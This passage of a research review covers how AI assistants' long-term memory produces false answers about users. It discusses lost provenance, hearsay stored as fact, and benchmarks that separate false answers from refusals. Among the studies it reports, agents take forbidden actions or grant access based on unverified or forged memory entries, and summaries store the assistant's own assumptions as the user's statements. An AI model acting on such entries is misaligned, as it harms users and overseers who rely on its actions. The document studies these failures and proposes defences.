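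The test used 15 simulated users who had not appeared in the system's training. Some questions came while a fact was still valid, and others after it had expired, when "Unknown" was the only correct answer. The overall score averages results across five kinds of fact, and the table also shows results for lasting facts, such as a profession, and brief ones, such as today's lunch.

| System | Overall | Lasting facts recalled | Lasting facts declined after expiry | Brief facts recalled | Brief facts declined after expiry |
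|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in weights, with no expiry | 42% | 70% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| Search of a text store that a 1.7B model manages | 50% | 39% | 53% | 36% | 74% |
| The same search, with a trained manager | 55% | 31% | 83% | 40% | 83% |
| Fading weights and trained reader | 56% | 34% | 78% | 83% | 35% |
| Text store with the true lifetimes, 122B model | 82% | 86% | 77% | 100% | 75% |

The new method can abstain on questions about facts held in weights, which the best conventional method never did. Its overall lead over the search with a trained manager is only one point, well within the margin of error. Its main weakness is recall of lasting facts, at only about a third. Because facts share weights, storing a later note about lunch can cause the user's profession to be forgotten sooner. When the researchers gave lasting facts their own weights, recall of these facts rose to 75%,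 but correct abstention after they expired fell to 27%.

With the true lifetimes, which showed which facts were still valid, the text store scored 64% even with the same 1.7B model, compared with 56% for the fading weights. Adding this information helped more than training a reader, which counts somewhat against the view that the answering step matters most.

The scored abstentions also involve expired facts, not facts the user never gave. The reader's training on empty locations might help it decline when asked for the name of Mara's dog. But the system sends similar questions to the same location, so a question about the user's own allergies might reach the trace of Mara's allergies.

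### Withholding doubtful memories

A system can also withhold a doubtful memory from the model. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, April 2026) tested this for coding agents, programs that write and repair software, using records of earlier repairs as the memories. Two different faults can produce almost the same error message, and the fix for one can make the other worse. The same problem arises when a question about the user's allergies retrieves the remark about Mara's allergies.

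Iscan's controller uses 16 measurements, such as the score of the best match, its lead over the second best, and how often memories have proved wrong in similar situations. It then shows the agent one memory, a summary of several memories, or no memory, or it asks for feedback. A wrong memory loses 4 points, a verified success gains 2, and a justified refusal gains 0.5. Ignoring the smaller terms, showing a memory has a higher expected score than refusing only if the memory is more than about 69% likely to be right.

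In a replay of past cases, ordinary retrieval supplied a wrong memory 17.5% of the time, while the controller never did. With the controller, the success rate, which includes justified refusals, rose from 50% to 62.5%. When Iscan removed the controller's options to withhold memories, the error rate returned to 17.5%. But on another test of 56 cases, the controller withheld every memory, including in the 42.9% of cases where it should have used one. It also made no errors on 32 deliberately misleading cases, but a system that never used its memory would have made none either.

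These tests used fixed labels in place of a real agent's success or failure, so no language model was tested. They show that a controller can learn to be cautious, but not that users would get better answers. Withholding a memory also does not stop the model from guessing. If a filter removed the remark about Mara's peanuts, the model would have no evidence about the user's allergies and would still have to decline to answer.

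### False entries that look like good evidence

Each of these remedies depends on some sign of weakness, such as a poor match or a faint trace. If an entry wrongly reads "User is allergic to peanuts", there is nothing to lower the model's confidence, and a filter would find a close match. Under REMORA's procedure, the false answer would follow from the record and even link to its source. When Jiang and colleagues planted false values, nearly all the resulting wrong answers likewise quoted the altered entry as evidence.

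*REMORA* acknowledges this weakness and shows how such entries can arise from speech. As the researchers added noise to clear recordings, the transcription software's word error rate rose from 5.7% to 10.6%, but the software never dropped more than 0.3% of the words. Almost all the errors were wrong words in place of the right ones. A misheard dose would therefore produce a fluent record, and the assistant would repeat it faithfully. Each record keeps the transcript beside the summary so that a user can catch a bad summary, but a misheard word would appear in both.

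Asking again would not expose the error either, because a model that reads the false allergy entry would probably answer "peanuts" every time. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave three different birthdays, which was a sign that it was guessing.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can't always separate false entries from true ones. Suppose that 1,000 entries look equally clear and 5% of them are false. The model would assign each one 95% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, it uses them all and gives 50 false answers. With a threshold of 99%, it declines every time and loses 950 correct answers to avoid those 50. No threshold removes only the false entries, because they all have the same confidence as the true ones.

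The view is therefore most convincing where evidence is missing or visibly weak, and there it overlaps with the view that storage is at fault. Ha and colleagues attributed nearly all answers without a basis in the conversation to storage, but they counted only the earliest step that failed. For example, a user might say in session 3 that her sister is allergic to peanuts. Storing only "allergic to peanuts" is an error, but a careful model would still ask whose allergy it is. If the entry instead reads "User is allergic to peanuts", the model has no reason to ask and would need the original remark to detect the error.

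## The view that stored facts lose track of who said them

On this view, many false memories are true statements stored without their source. A relative's trait is recorded as the user's, the assistant's own suggestion as the user's choice, or a guess as a fact. For example, if a user mentions a relative's peanut allergy, the entry "User is allergic to peanuts" is wrong only about who has the allergy.

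This would explain why checks on shared wording, better searches and cautious models all let such an entry through. The entry lacks provenance, the record of who said something, when, and whether they stated it or someone inferred it.

### How Mara's allergy becomes the user's

The error can build up over many sessions without any step inventing a detail:

1. In session 3, the user writes: "Mara's coming on Saturday, so no satay. Peanut allergy." The last two words name nobody, though a human reader would know whose allergy it is.
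2. Extraction produces two entries, "Mara is coming on Saturday" and "Peanut allergy". The system files both under the user's account.
3. During a later update, the system rewrites its entries as full sentences about the account holder. The second becomes "User has a peanut allergy", with no date and no link to session 3.
4. In session 31, the user asks for a noodle recipe. Retrieval returns the entry, and the assistant mentions that it has left out peanuts because of her allergy. She copies the recipe and moves on.
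5. Extraction now processes session 31, which contains a remark about the user's allergy and no objection. It adds "User prefers recipes without peanuts".
6. In session 60, she asks what she is allergic to. Both entries match, and the assistant answers "peanuts".

After step 2, a link to session 3 would have been enough to repair the entry. After step 5, the store seems to contain two pieces of evidence, but the second comes entirely from the first.

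### Facts about the wrong person

Systems seem to handle the simplest version of this problem well. In a test from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who likes jasmine tea buys more of it as a birthday present for a sister. Two memory writers processed ten conversations of this kind, and every memory they produced kept the sister as the recipient. Most of the real ChatGPT memories that Dash analysed were also grounded in what users had said, which is somewhat reassuring. But the sentence about the tea names the sister, which makes it much easier to handle than a stray "Peanut allergy".

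Confusion is more common when people share a name. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, examined the text that a memory system gives the model before it responds. In their artificial benchmark, 223 of 1,200 requests contained an ambiguous name. For 145 of these (65%), the retrieved text included a fact about the wrong person. In 94 of those 145, the right fact came first and the wrong one came later, so checking only the top result would have missed the error.

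Deng and Sinchaisri point out that a strict filter that keeps only facts about the recipient of a message can discard facts about third parties. If the user were writing to a caterer about Mara's birthday, the filter could remove the record of Mara's allergy. An update filed under the wrong heading can also replace a correct fact. When the researchers introduced such errors at a rate of 20%, the current fact disappeared for 22.5% of requests.

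*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested confusion between people with different names. Its benchmark sorts errors into summary, storage, retrieval and reasoning failures, which roughly match the steps of extraction, update, retrieval and answering. For example, shortening "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts" is a summary failure.

They tested Mem0 and three other systems: A-MEM, which writes long linked notes; SimpleMem, which compresses conversations; and StructMem, which builds a network of people and events. One task uses 100 short essays, each about a named person, with three questions per essay. After an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who gets hives from shellfish, a question might be whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. Of the 300 questions, 52.3% name someone the system should know nothing about, so it should abstain.

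All four systems did fairly well on these questions, but retrieving more entries could make the answers worse. With 20 entries instead of 5, the answering model, GPT-5 mini, sometimes wrote that it did not remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. The search returns a set number of entries even if none of them contains the answer. If nothing is stored about Noah's diet, the search fills the extra places with the closest entries it finds, such as those about other people's diets.

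Garg and colleagues attribute this to the answering model, which seems right. The model apparently detected that it had no information about the person, so the error looks more like a failure to abstain than a loss of provenance. Using stronger models inside the memory systems generally did not help either. Accuracy on most tasks stayed level or fell, partly because some stronger models wrote wordier entries that cluttered the context.

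The benchmark measures misattribution only roughly. Its names come from a pool of 30, so if all 100 essays share one store and the names are spread evenly, about 97% of the supposedly unknown people are the subject of another essay. "I have no information about Noah Brooks" would then be false, even though declining the shellfish question would be right. The model judge also counts a detail as stored when it is attached to the wrong person, and treats any resulting loss as a summary failure, so misattribution has no score of its own. People checked 364 of the judge's classifications, but none involved a reasoning failure, so its accuracy on those failures is unknown.

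### Suggestions recorded as decisions

Memory systems have more trouble telling the assistant's words from the user's. On the HaluMem benchmark, Mem0 and MemOS stored about half of the details that only the assistant had mentioned.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking. In one version of the history the user accepts the proposal, and in the other the user ignores it and changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down in the first case and ask the user in the second.

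The researchers ran two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two different models. Of the ignored proposals that stayed in memory, 86% to 100% appeared there as confirmed information or facts about the user. The agents handled both versions correctly in only 6% to 21% of pairs.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, covered more kinds of source. They wrote 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of a pair. In one, the user states the claim, and in the other it comes from a source such as the assistant, an outside report or a software tool. They tested seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them based on existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some claims from other sources as something stronger, for example recording a suggestion as the user's decision.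 The remaining combination avoided this error only by storing none of these claims.

On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not made, stored 8.2% with the source intact, and stored 17.8% in a form that gave the claim too much authority. Stored claims therefore lost their source about two times in three. The omissions had hidden much of this problem. Under the same basic instructions, the share stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8% when the researchers marked the claim as something to keep.

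These histories come from customer service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, and the researchers inserted the claims. The rates show how easily a source gets lost, but they don't predict how often this happens in ordinary chats.

### Hearsay rewritten as fact

A remark can also lose the doubt that came with it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with an agent that decides who may open which files. A user mentions that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator, but in fact she is only allowed to view files. A memory product stores the remark, and the agent receives the entry when Alice asks for access.

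Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, turned all five versions of the remark into plain statements of fact, such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". This happened after a single rewrite, so the problem does not depend on repeated consolidation. A system that stored the messages word for word still recorded the user as the speaker.

Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompt in different wordings to find out what the agent was responding to. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly granted. The effective maximum was 81%, given the mix of requests.

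| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

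Naming the user as the source made little difference, except with Haiku. Expressing doubt made a large difference, although most models did not treat "reportedly" as a hedge. By the same pattern, if a user said "I think Mara is probably allergic to peanuts", it would be safe to store those exact words but risky to shorten them to "Mara is allergic to peanuts".

The first part of the experiment is weaker than its description suggests. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but all five state flatly that Alice has the new role. The products removed the speaker but had no expressed doubt to remove. A small test of Zep gives better evidence about hearsay. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a plain fact for 11 of 12 people, but never did so with "probably". It also kept the original messages, so the doubt was recoverable.

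*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that memory notes can also turn a passing remark into a lasting trait. Five models wrote notes after a chat on a topic such as organising a garage. When the chat included a passing remark, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when it did not. However, those percentages presumably include notes that reported the remark faithfully. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the notes clearly changed later answers for only one model, DeepSeek.

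### From memory to reply and back into memory

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) reports a close parallel to steps 4 and 5 of the peanut story, where the assistant repeats an error and then stores its own repetition. The paper is about privacy, and examines how much an assistant's memory comes to reveal about its user. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users for 80 sessions each. Every user had 24 traits, such as age, occupation and type of housing, taken from a respondent to a US census survey. After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary, and the assistant received all earlier summaries in the next session.

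This loop has three steps. First, the assistant mentions a trait, often by assuming it rather than stating it. The user then confirms it, corrects it, declines to discuss it, or says nothing about it. Finally, the next summary records the result, and the assistant can mention the trait again.

About 38% of replies carried forward something from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28% of the traits the assistant mentioned, corrected 5%, and did neither for 66%. The summary instructions were to record only what the user had said, but roughly one in eight recorded traits or clues was a value that only the assistant had given and the user had not contradicted.

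Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the loop reinforces itself. For ten sessions, they removed mentions of certain traits from the assistant's replies. Later disclosures of those traits fell about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message alone would predict.

Most of the information that passed through the loop was true. About 3% of replies carried forward a wrong value. The simulated users corrected 31% of these, but 45% went into the next summary uncorrected. A third appeared again when the model next tried to infer the user's traits, which it did every five sessions. With about 380 replies per user, this comes to roughly five uncorrected records of a wrong value over the 80 sessions, some of which may repeat the same mistake.

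The study therefore measured wrong details surviving from one session to the next, but only with simulated users and only until the next check. It did not test whether a user who later asked about the trait would get a false answer. The claim that real users' records fill up with false details in this way is an inference. A pilot with eight people gives it some support, because they left 80% of the assistant's mentions of such traits unchallenged. However, the researchers had asked them not to state these traits and did not record which mentions were wrong.

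Memory also reduced the share of replies containing an assumption about the user with no basis in anything they had said, which was 10.9% without memory and 7.1% with it. Some of the remembered facts presumably replaced guesses.

As a remedy, the researchers tell the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a user's traits unless the user brings them up. In tests with two of the models, this cut the share of replies with such mentions from 54% to 12%. Helpfulness barely changed, going from 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5, while consistency with earlier sessions fell from 4.5 to 4.2. But users can't correct a false entry if they never hear about it.

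### Entries that keep their source

The more direct remedy is to store the source with the fact. For the peanut story, the store might hold these two entries:

| Field | Entry from session 3 | Entry from session 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Allergic to peanuts | Allergic to peanuts |
| About | Mara, the user's sister | The user |
| Speaker | The user | The assistant |
| Date | Date of session 3 | Date of session 31 |
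| Status | Stated | Assumed, never confirmed |
| Source | Link to the user's message | Link to the assistant's reply |

A model given both entries could detect that the only evidence for the user's own allergy is a remark by the assistant.

Several designs record parts of this. *Gated Memory* (2026) labels each fact as stated or inferred. A request for "gift ideas for my son" implies that the user has a son, so that fact is labeled "inferred". In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the original evidence, the cues that help a search find it, and the claims it supports. Only supported claims may serve as facts in an answer. They report better results than existing memory systems on LoCoMo and another benchmark, especially on questions about sources and dates.

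How a stored entry records its source strongly affects whether a model acts on it. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim that the user had never made and a task that would tempt the model to act on it. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases when the entry had lost its source, and in 40.5% when its wording named the source. A separate label for the claim's authority cut the rate to 5.8%, and the label and wording together cut it to 2.7%. The models also completed slightly more of the legitimate tasks.

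In Kwon's test, by contrast, a note that an entry was "unverified" worked poorly. With Mem0's entries, the agents still wrongly granted 38% of requests on average, compared with 72% without the note. Most of the models in the label experiment are newer, which may explain part of the difference. But even in that experiment, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when only the label showed the source.

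Keeping the original conversation is not enough. When Chen and colleagues gave models the full history, which showed whether the user had accepted the proposal, Qwen3.8-Flash handled only 14% of the pairs correctly and DeepSeek-Flash 7%. This counts against the idea that lost provenance is the whole problem. In another experiment, the researchers added a list of proposals with the user's response to each, and a check before any important action. Scores with the full history rose from 13% to 49% for Qwen and from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek.

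When Kwon told the extraction model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements stayed usable. The three models tested did even better with a reliable staff directory to consult, making no wrong grants. For a personal fact, the assistant could check the user's original message or ask her.

### What provenance costs

Extra fields make every entry longer, and a person or program has to fill them in. *Gated Memory* has a model compare each candidate fact with the complete original message, which adds work for every fact. Links to old messages work only while those messages exist. If the user deletes session 3, a system may keep the entry about Mara but no longer be able to check it.

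Careful records can make an assistant more tiresome to use. After the change to the extraction instructions, Kwon's agent referred 70% of the hearsay cases to someone else, up from 35%. People also agree to things without saying so. In real chats that Chen and colleagues examined, users tacitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and did not take up 24.3%. An assistant that required an explicit yes would keep asking about arrangements that users thought they had settled.

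The labels can be wrong or forged. In the access test, a claim that falsely cited an official record worked as well as a true one, so the store should not rely on the text of a message to identify a claim's source. In a full test from conversation to action, Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that supported each entry, and the software then looked up who had sent it. Of 4,453 labels, 0.6% gave a claim too much authority and 0.7% gave it too little. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% of cases to none.

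That method would still miss the error in step 3 of the peanut story. The supporting message comes from the user, so the label would mark "User has a peanut allergy" as her own statement. The system can distinguish the user from the assistant by checking who sent the message, but it has to understand the message to tell whether it is about the user or her sister.

Labels also cannot recover a fact that was never stored. In the same full test, the assistant completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without labels. The system had stored only 256 of the 350 facts that users had stated themselves, so the other 94 had no entry to label.

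## Whether better recall makes false answers rarer as histories grow

The four views lead to different predictions about what happens as a history grows. If storage is at fault, every new session brings another chance to write a bad entry or damage an old one. If retrieval is at fault, the evidence is still stored but gets harder to find among similar messages. If lost provenance is at fault, a store that records its sources should stay more reliable than one that doesn't. If the answering model is at fault, better recall will help less than expected, because the model will still answer whenever recall fails.

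Better recall could make false answers rarer or more common. When a system finds more facts, the model has to guess less often. But the system may also return more distracting memories, which could make the model less likely to decline to answer.

### Facts first, conversations second

Most memory benchmarks start from conversations and work out the questions and answers afterwards, which lets errors into the answer key. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) started with the facts instead. A program wrote a timeline of facts for each fictional user, recording when each fact was true, how quickly facts of that kind change, and whether the fact came up in chat, in an email the user sent or in one the user received. Amazon's Nova Pro then turned each event into a chat session or an email, and an automatic check confirmed that the planted facts appeared in the text.

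The questions came from the timeline. As a final check, a model with the complete text tried to answer 220 of them, and Spencer dropped the five it failed. Those five depended on emails from other people, which the model did not treat as fact. Neither check systematically tested for details that Nova Pro had added, and at least one such addition was found.

Spencer compared five memory designs.

| Design | What it keeps | What the answering model receives |
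|---|---|---|
| Size-limited summary | One text that a model revises, dropping material when space runs out | The whole summary, about 1,180 tokens |
| Vector store | Every entry | The entries closest in meaning to the question |
| Graph | People, things and the links between them, with the source of each link | The part of the graph that matches the question |
| First hybrid | The graph, turned into a summary by fixed rules | That summary |
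| Layered system | The graph and a dated record of each event | A summary that a model writes from both, plus the matching part of the graph |

In a short test with 14 users and 275 questions, the first hybrid came last of five designs, with 89.5%, and Spencer left it out of the long test. The long test followed six other users for nine weeks, with 108 questions at each of weeks 3, 6 and 9. Each system answered every question three times, for 972 answers per system. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the model judge.

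### How the ranking reversed

| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 | Early facts, week 3 | Early facts, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-limited summary | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% | 96.3% | 72.2% |
| Vector store | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Full-history reading | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% | – | – |
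| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% | – | – |

At week 3 the summary gave 17 more right answers than the graph, but at week 9 it gave 39 fewer, having run out of space and dropped the oldest material. Full-history reading answered 160 of 162 questions about early facts correctly over the three dates, so those facts had not become harder to use. The vector store discards nothing, but it also did badly on early facts because it ranked newer entries on similar topics above them. If the user mentioned Mara's allergy in week 1, by week 9 the summary might have lost it, and the vector store might return last week's dinner plans instead.

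The graph's rise from 76% to 90% exaggerates its improvement. The later questions were probably easier, since full-history reading also gained 6.5 points despite having more text to get through. Compared with full-history reading, the graph went from 6.5 points behind to 1.5 points ahead, while the summary went from 1.2 points behind to 10.5 behind. The graph therefore still overtook the summary after allowing for easier questions.

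With only six users, one unusual history could have produced the result, but between weeks 3 and 9 the gap between graph and summary moved in the graph's favour for five users and stayed the same for the sixth. When Spencer had a second model, DeepSeek v3.2, mark every answer again, the gap moved in the graph's favour for all six.

A complete nine-week history contained only about 5,200 tokens, compared with 115,000 for the shorter histories in LongMemEval. The reversal therefore shows what happens when a history outgrows a very small summary. Spencer suggests that the studies that found retrieval more important than storage did so because their histories were short, but one of their benchmarks was LongMemEval, whose histories contain over 20 times as much text.

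### Full-history reading and the second judge

At week 9, the layered system scored higher than full-history reading when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers (93.2% to 88.9%), but lower when DeepSeek judged them (80.2% to 84.0%). DeepSeek was stricter in general. Of 8,985 answers in both tests, it rejected 1,029 that Sonnet had accepted and accepted only 54 that Sonnet had rejected. Spencer planned to have people mark the disputed comparisons.

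On the short test, full-history reading scored 97.9% and the layered system 96.8%, so the memory system did not improve accuracy there. However, at week 9 it used about half as many tokens per question, and this saving should grow with the history. Full-history reading may also lose accuracy in much longer records, as it did in *Convomem Benchmark*, where its overall score fell from 82% to about 65% at 300 conversations.

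There are other reasons for caution about the layered system's scores. Spencer, the study's only author, designed the system after seeing how the first hybrid failed on the short test, and released it as a software library called Veracium. The long test's six users came after that design, which makes its result more trustworthy. But a single model wrote all the answers, and one that reads long texts better or declines more readily could change the ranking.

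### Badly written facts and missing senders

Spencer also checked what the systems had stored about 11 of the users in the short test. A two-stage process, in which one step drafts records and another edits them, stored 84.5% of the facts correctly. Single-step extraction stored 74.6% correctly and made about twice as many errors, but used less than a quarter of the tokens.

When a fact was missing or distorted in the store, the system failed on the question about it 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the fact was intact. About four fifths of all failures involved a missing or distorted fact, which strongly supports the storage view. The link may not be entirely causal, because a complicated fact is hard both to store and to answer questions about. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged both the entries and the answers, so the same misjudgement could affect both. The failures include refusals,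 so the audit doesn't show how many missing or distorted facts led to false answers.

In one storage error, the system filed an allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry for a passing cold later replaced it. Replacing the old entry is right for a temporary condition, but the allergy should not have been stored there. The longer the history, the more chances there are for a later update to overwrite a misfiled fact.

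The provenance view gets some support from false claims that Spencer planted in received emails, such as a notice about a subscription the user did not have. Each of the 14 questions about these claims was asked three times. The model never stated a planted claim as fact when it used the graph, which attributes a stranger's claim to that stranger. It also never did so when it read the full history, because the original text still included the sender's name. The size-limited summary and the layered system each failed on two of the 14 questions, which is too small a difference to prove that missing sender names were the cause.

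### Confident errors and mistaken refusals

To find out whether the systems with better recall gave fewer false answers, Spencer took the replies that the judge had marked wrong and searched them for phrases such as "don't have" and "no record". Replies with such a phrase counted as abstentions, and the rest as false answers. The judge had marked correct refusals as right, for instance when the user asked about a dog they had never mentioned, so the abstentions in this count are mistaken refusals, mostly over-abstention.

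The table combines all three dates. The last column applies DeepSeek's marks to the same replies and is calculated from rounded percentages.

| System | Right | False answers | Mistaken refusals | False answers as a share of errors | False answers by DeepSeek's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered system | 840 | 124 | 8 | 93.9% | 229 |
| Graph | 795 | 148 | 29 | 83.6% | 223 |
| Size-limited summary | 775 | 142 | 55 | 72.1% | 221 |
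| Vector store | 709 | 165 | 98 | 62.7% | 232 |

When the layered system was wrong, it gave a false answer with no warning 93.9% of the time. Spencer rightly treats this as a danger, because a user can't tell such an answer from a correct one. But the share is high mainly because the layered system seldom refused by mistake. It gave a false answer to 12.8% of all questions, compared with 17.0% for the vector store.

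Excluding mistaken refusals, the layered system was right in 840 of 964 replies (87%) and the vector store in 709 of 874 (81%). Both figures include correct refusals. The control with no memory was right 159 times, presumably almost always because it declined to answer. If 159 of each system's correct replies were also refusals, the layered system was right on about 85% of the questions it answered and the vector store on about 77%.

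Under the earlier scoring rule, with a penalty of c points for each false answer, the totals are

**layered system: 840 − 124c;  vector store: 709 − 165c**

The layered system leads by 131 + 41c points, where c is the penalty, so it leads at every penalty and by more as the penalty rises. At c = 4, it scores 344 and the vector store scores 49. It would still lead if mistaken refusals received full credit, with 848 points to the vector store's 807 before any penalty. By these counts, the vector store's more frequent refusals are not a reason to prefer it.

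The layered system still isn't safe enough for every question. For a fact such as a peanut allergy, where c might be 99, it would score about −11,400 and the vector store about −15,600, both far worse than an assistant that declined every question.

DeepSeek's grades weaken the case that better recall prevents false answers. The layered system still beats the vector store whatever the penalty for a false answer, with about 704 right answers to 601. But the two gave almost the same number of false answers, 229 and 232. By these grades, the layered system mostly gave right answers where the vector store had refused. Reading the full history gave the fewest false answers, about 176.

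Spencer's totals also allow a rough estimate of how false answers changed over time. The layered system made 64 errors at week 3 and 22 at week 9, as marked by Claude Sonnet 5. Only eight of its errors in the whole test were mistaken refusals, so at least 56 of its errors at week 3 and at most 22 at week 9 were false answers. So its false answers fell by more than half while the history grew. Some of that drop must come from the easier questions, because errors from full-history reading also fell, from 57 to 36. With the summary, errors rose from 61 to 70, but there were too many mistaken refusals to tell whether false answers rose too.

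### Updated facts in longer conversations

Facts that change are a harder test. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) had a model read one session at a time, rewriting notes of at most 300 characters after each, and then answer questions from the notes alone. On 25 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, GPT-4.1 mini scored 68% when the history had about two sessions and 28% when it had about 48. The extra sessions were unrelated to the questions, so the model lost the facts even though they were not updated again.

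Allowing 24 times as much space for notes left the score at 28%. Four answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. With so few questions, Patel can't rule out a moderate benefit, but the small size of the notes was not the only problem.

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, found a likely reason. They gave models logs of who had gained or lost access to a service and asked whether a given request was still allowed. Qwen2.5-14B kept a running record of current permissions, limited to 256 tokens. After 256 events, the record averaged only 171 tokens, yet it mentioned the person and service in question in only 8 of 80 cases. The model had dropped items that looked inactive and never restored them. It understood the events, since it read 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when shown them one at a time. When a program used those readings to update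 the record, accuracy rose from chance to 80%.

As with Mem0 on HaluMem's longer histories, losing facts doesn't necessarily produce invented details. In one of Patel's examples, GPT-5.4 had lost the fact that Rachel had moved to the suburbs and replied that it had no information about her. In another, an assistant told a user who had tried four Korean restaurants that they hadn't mentioned any. That reply is false, but it wrongly denies a detail rather than inventing one. Patel did not count how often this happened.

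### Tests with stronger models

GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are well behind the best models of December 2026. Patel tested GPT-5.4 on the two-session histories but not on the long ones. It scored 92% with the full text and 77% with notes, so it lost facts even in a short history. Using a stronger model inside a memory system often brings little improvement.

Stronger models seem to help more with full-history reading, but only up to a point. In Guo and Guo's access logs, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than chance after 256 events, while gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, still scored 95%. After 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b had fallen to 87%, but it scored 99% when given a list of current permissions compiled by a program. Access logs are much more regular than conversation, so a list may become the better option at a different history length in chats.

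Results from BEAM, a benchmark of long conversations, suggest that even a leading model loses accuracy as histories grow. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (Alibaba's MAI Team, 2026), Claude Opus 5 read the whole history and scored 82.2 at about 100,000 tokens, 73.6 at 500,000 and 54.8 at a million. Qwen3-30B, a far weaker model, scored only 24.4 at the shortest length in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used slightly different marking rules.

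A memory system can decline faster than full-history reading as histories grow. In *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), A-MEM's score fell from about 95% on the shortest histories to 74% on the longest, while the score for full-history reading stayed high.

Few of these tests separate false answers from refusals, but *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested memory systems with GPT-5.1 on conversations between simulated patients and a doctor. Confident false answers made up 60% to 92% of errors, depending on the system. Letta, the most accurate memory system on the basic histories, was right about 51% of the time, and 80% of its errors were confident false answers. ReMem, one of the least accurate, was right about 34% of the time, and 60% of its errors were confident false answers. If these figures all describe the same answers, both systems answered roughly 40%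 of the questions falsely. This matches DeepSeek's results in Spencer's test, where better recall replaced refusals with right answers but barely changed the number of false ones.

The benchmark also added about 200 sessions per patient, some with general health questions and some about relatives with their own conditions. Average accuracy fell for every method, including from 51.6% to 38.8% for full-history reading and from 51.2% to 41.6% for Letta.

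Giving the model more text can also make it worse at declining to answer. In *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, Kim and Koch (2026) used a fixed search on BEAM and varied how many passages Qwen2.5-14B received. With three passages instead of ten, its score fell by 7.3 points on questions with an answer and rose by 11.4 points on questions it should decline. The extra passages probably contained facts needed for the answerable questions, but tempting, irrelevant text for the others. However, Kim and Koch found scoring errors, including a zero for a reply that had correctly reported no information, and they don't claim that the model actually declined correctly more often.

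Zhou and colleagues found weak evidence of the same trade-off on LongMemEval. Searching the original messages beat the best memory systems overall, by 73.2% to 69.0%, but it got two fewer questions right among those without an answer, of which there were only 30.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

An experiment to settle this would vary the length of the history but keep the same users and questions, so that easier questions could not be mistaken for better memory. Some of the added sessions should be unrelated, as in Patel's test. Others should involve similar people and revised facts, since the assistant is much more likely to confuse Mara's allergy with that of the user's brother than with something from a chat about mathematics. Some questions should be about facts the user never gave.

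Spencer proposes combining each way of writing memories with each kind of store, under equal token limits. Also varying the search method and the answering model, with one change at a time, would test all four views.

| Change to the system | Result that would support the view |
|---|---|
| Replace the stored entries with entries that people have checked | Storage: false answers fall, and stop rising with length |
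| Give the model the right entries from the existing store | Retrieval: most of the loss from longer histories disappears |
| Use a model trained to decline when evidence is missing | Answering: false answers fall at every length, with few new mistaken refusals |
| Restore the speaker, person and date to each entry | Provenance: misattributions fall, and hearsay no longer turns into fact |

People would need to mark a large sample of the replies and record right answers, false answers, correct refusals and mistaken refusals separately. The main result should be the number of false answers per 100 questions, because false answers can make up a larger share of errors even as their number falls.

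The experiment would also have to be much larger than Spencer's. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference between 12.8% and 17.0% takes about 1,150 independent questions per system at each length. Spencer's long test had 108 questions at each date, from six users. Giving every system the same questions would reduce the number needed, but having several questions about the same user would increase it, because those questions are not fully independent.

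## Whether the tests measure fabrication and abstention fairly

Most published results for memory systems give only the share of questions answered correctly. This figure doesn't separate false answers from mistaken refusals, and many tests contain no questions that an assistant should decline to answer. A system could therefore rise in the rankings while inventing more details about its users.

### The adversarial questions in LoCoMo

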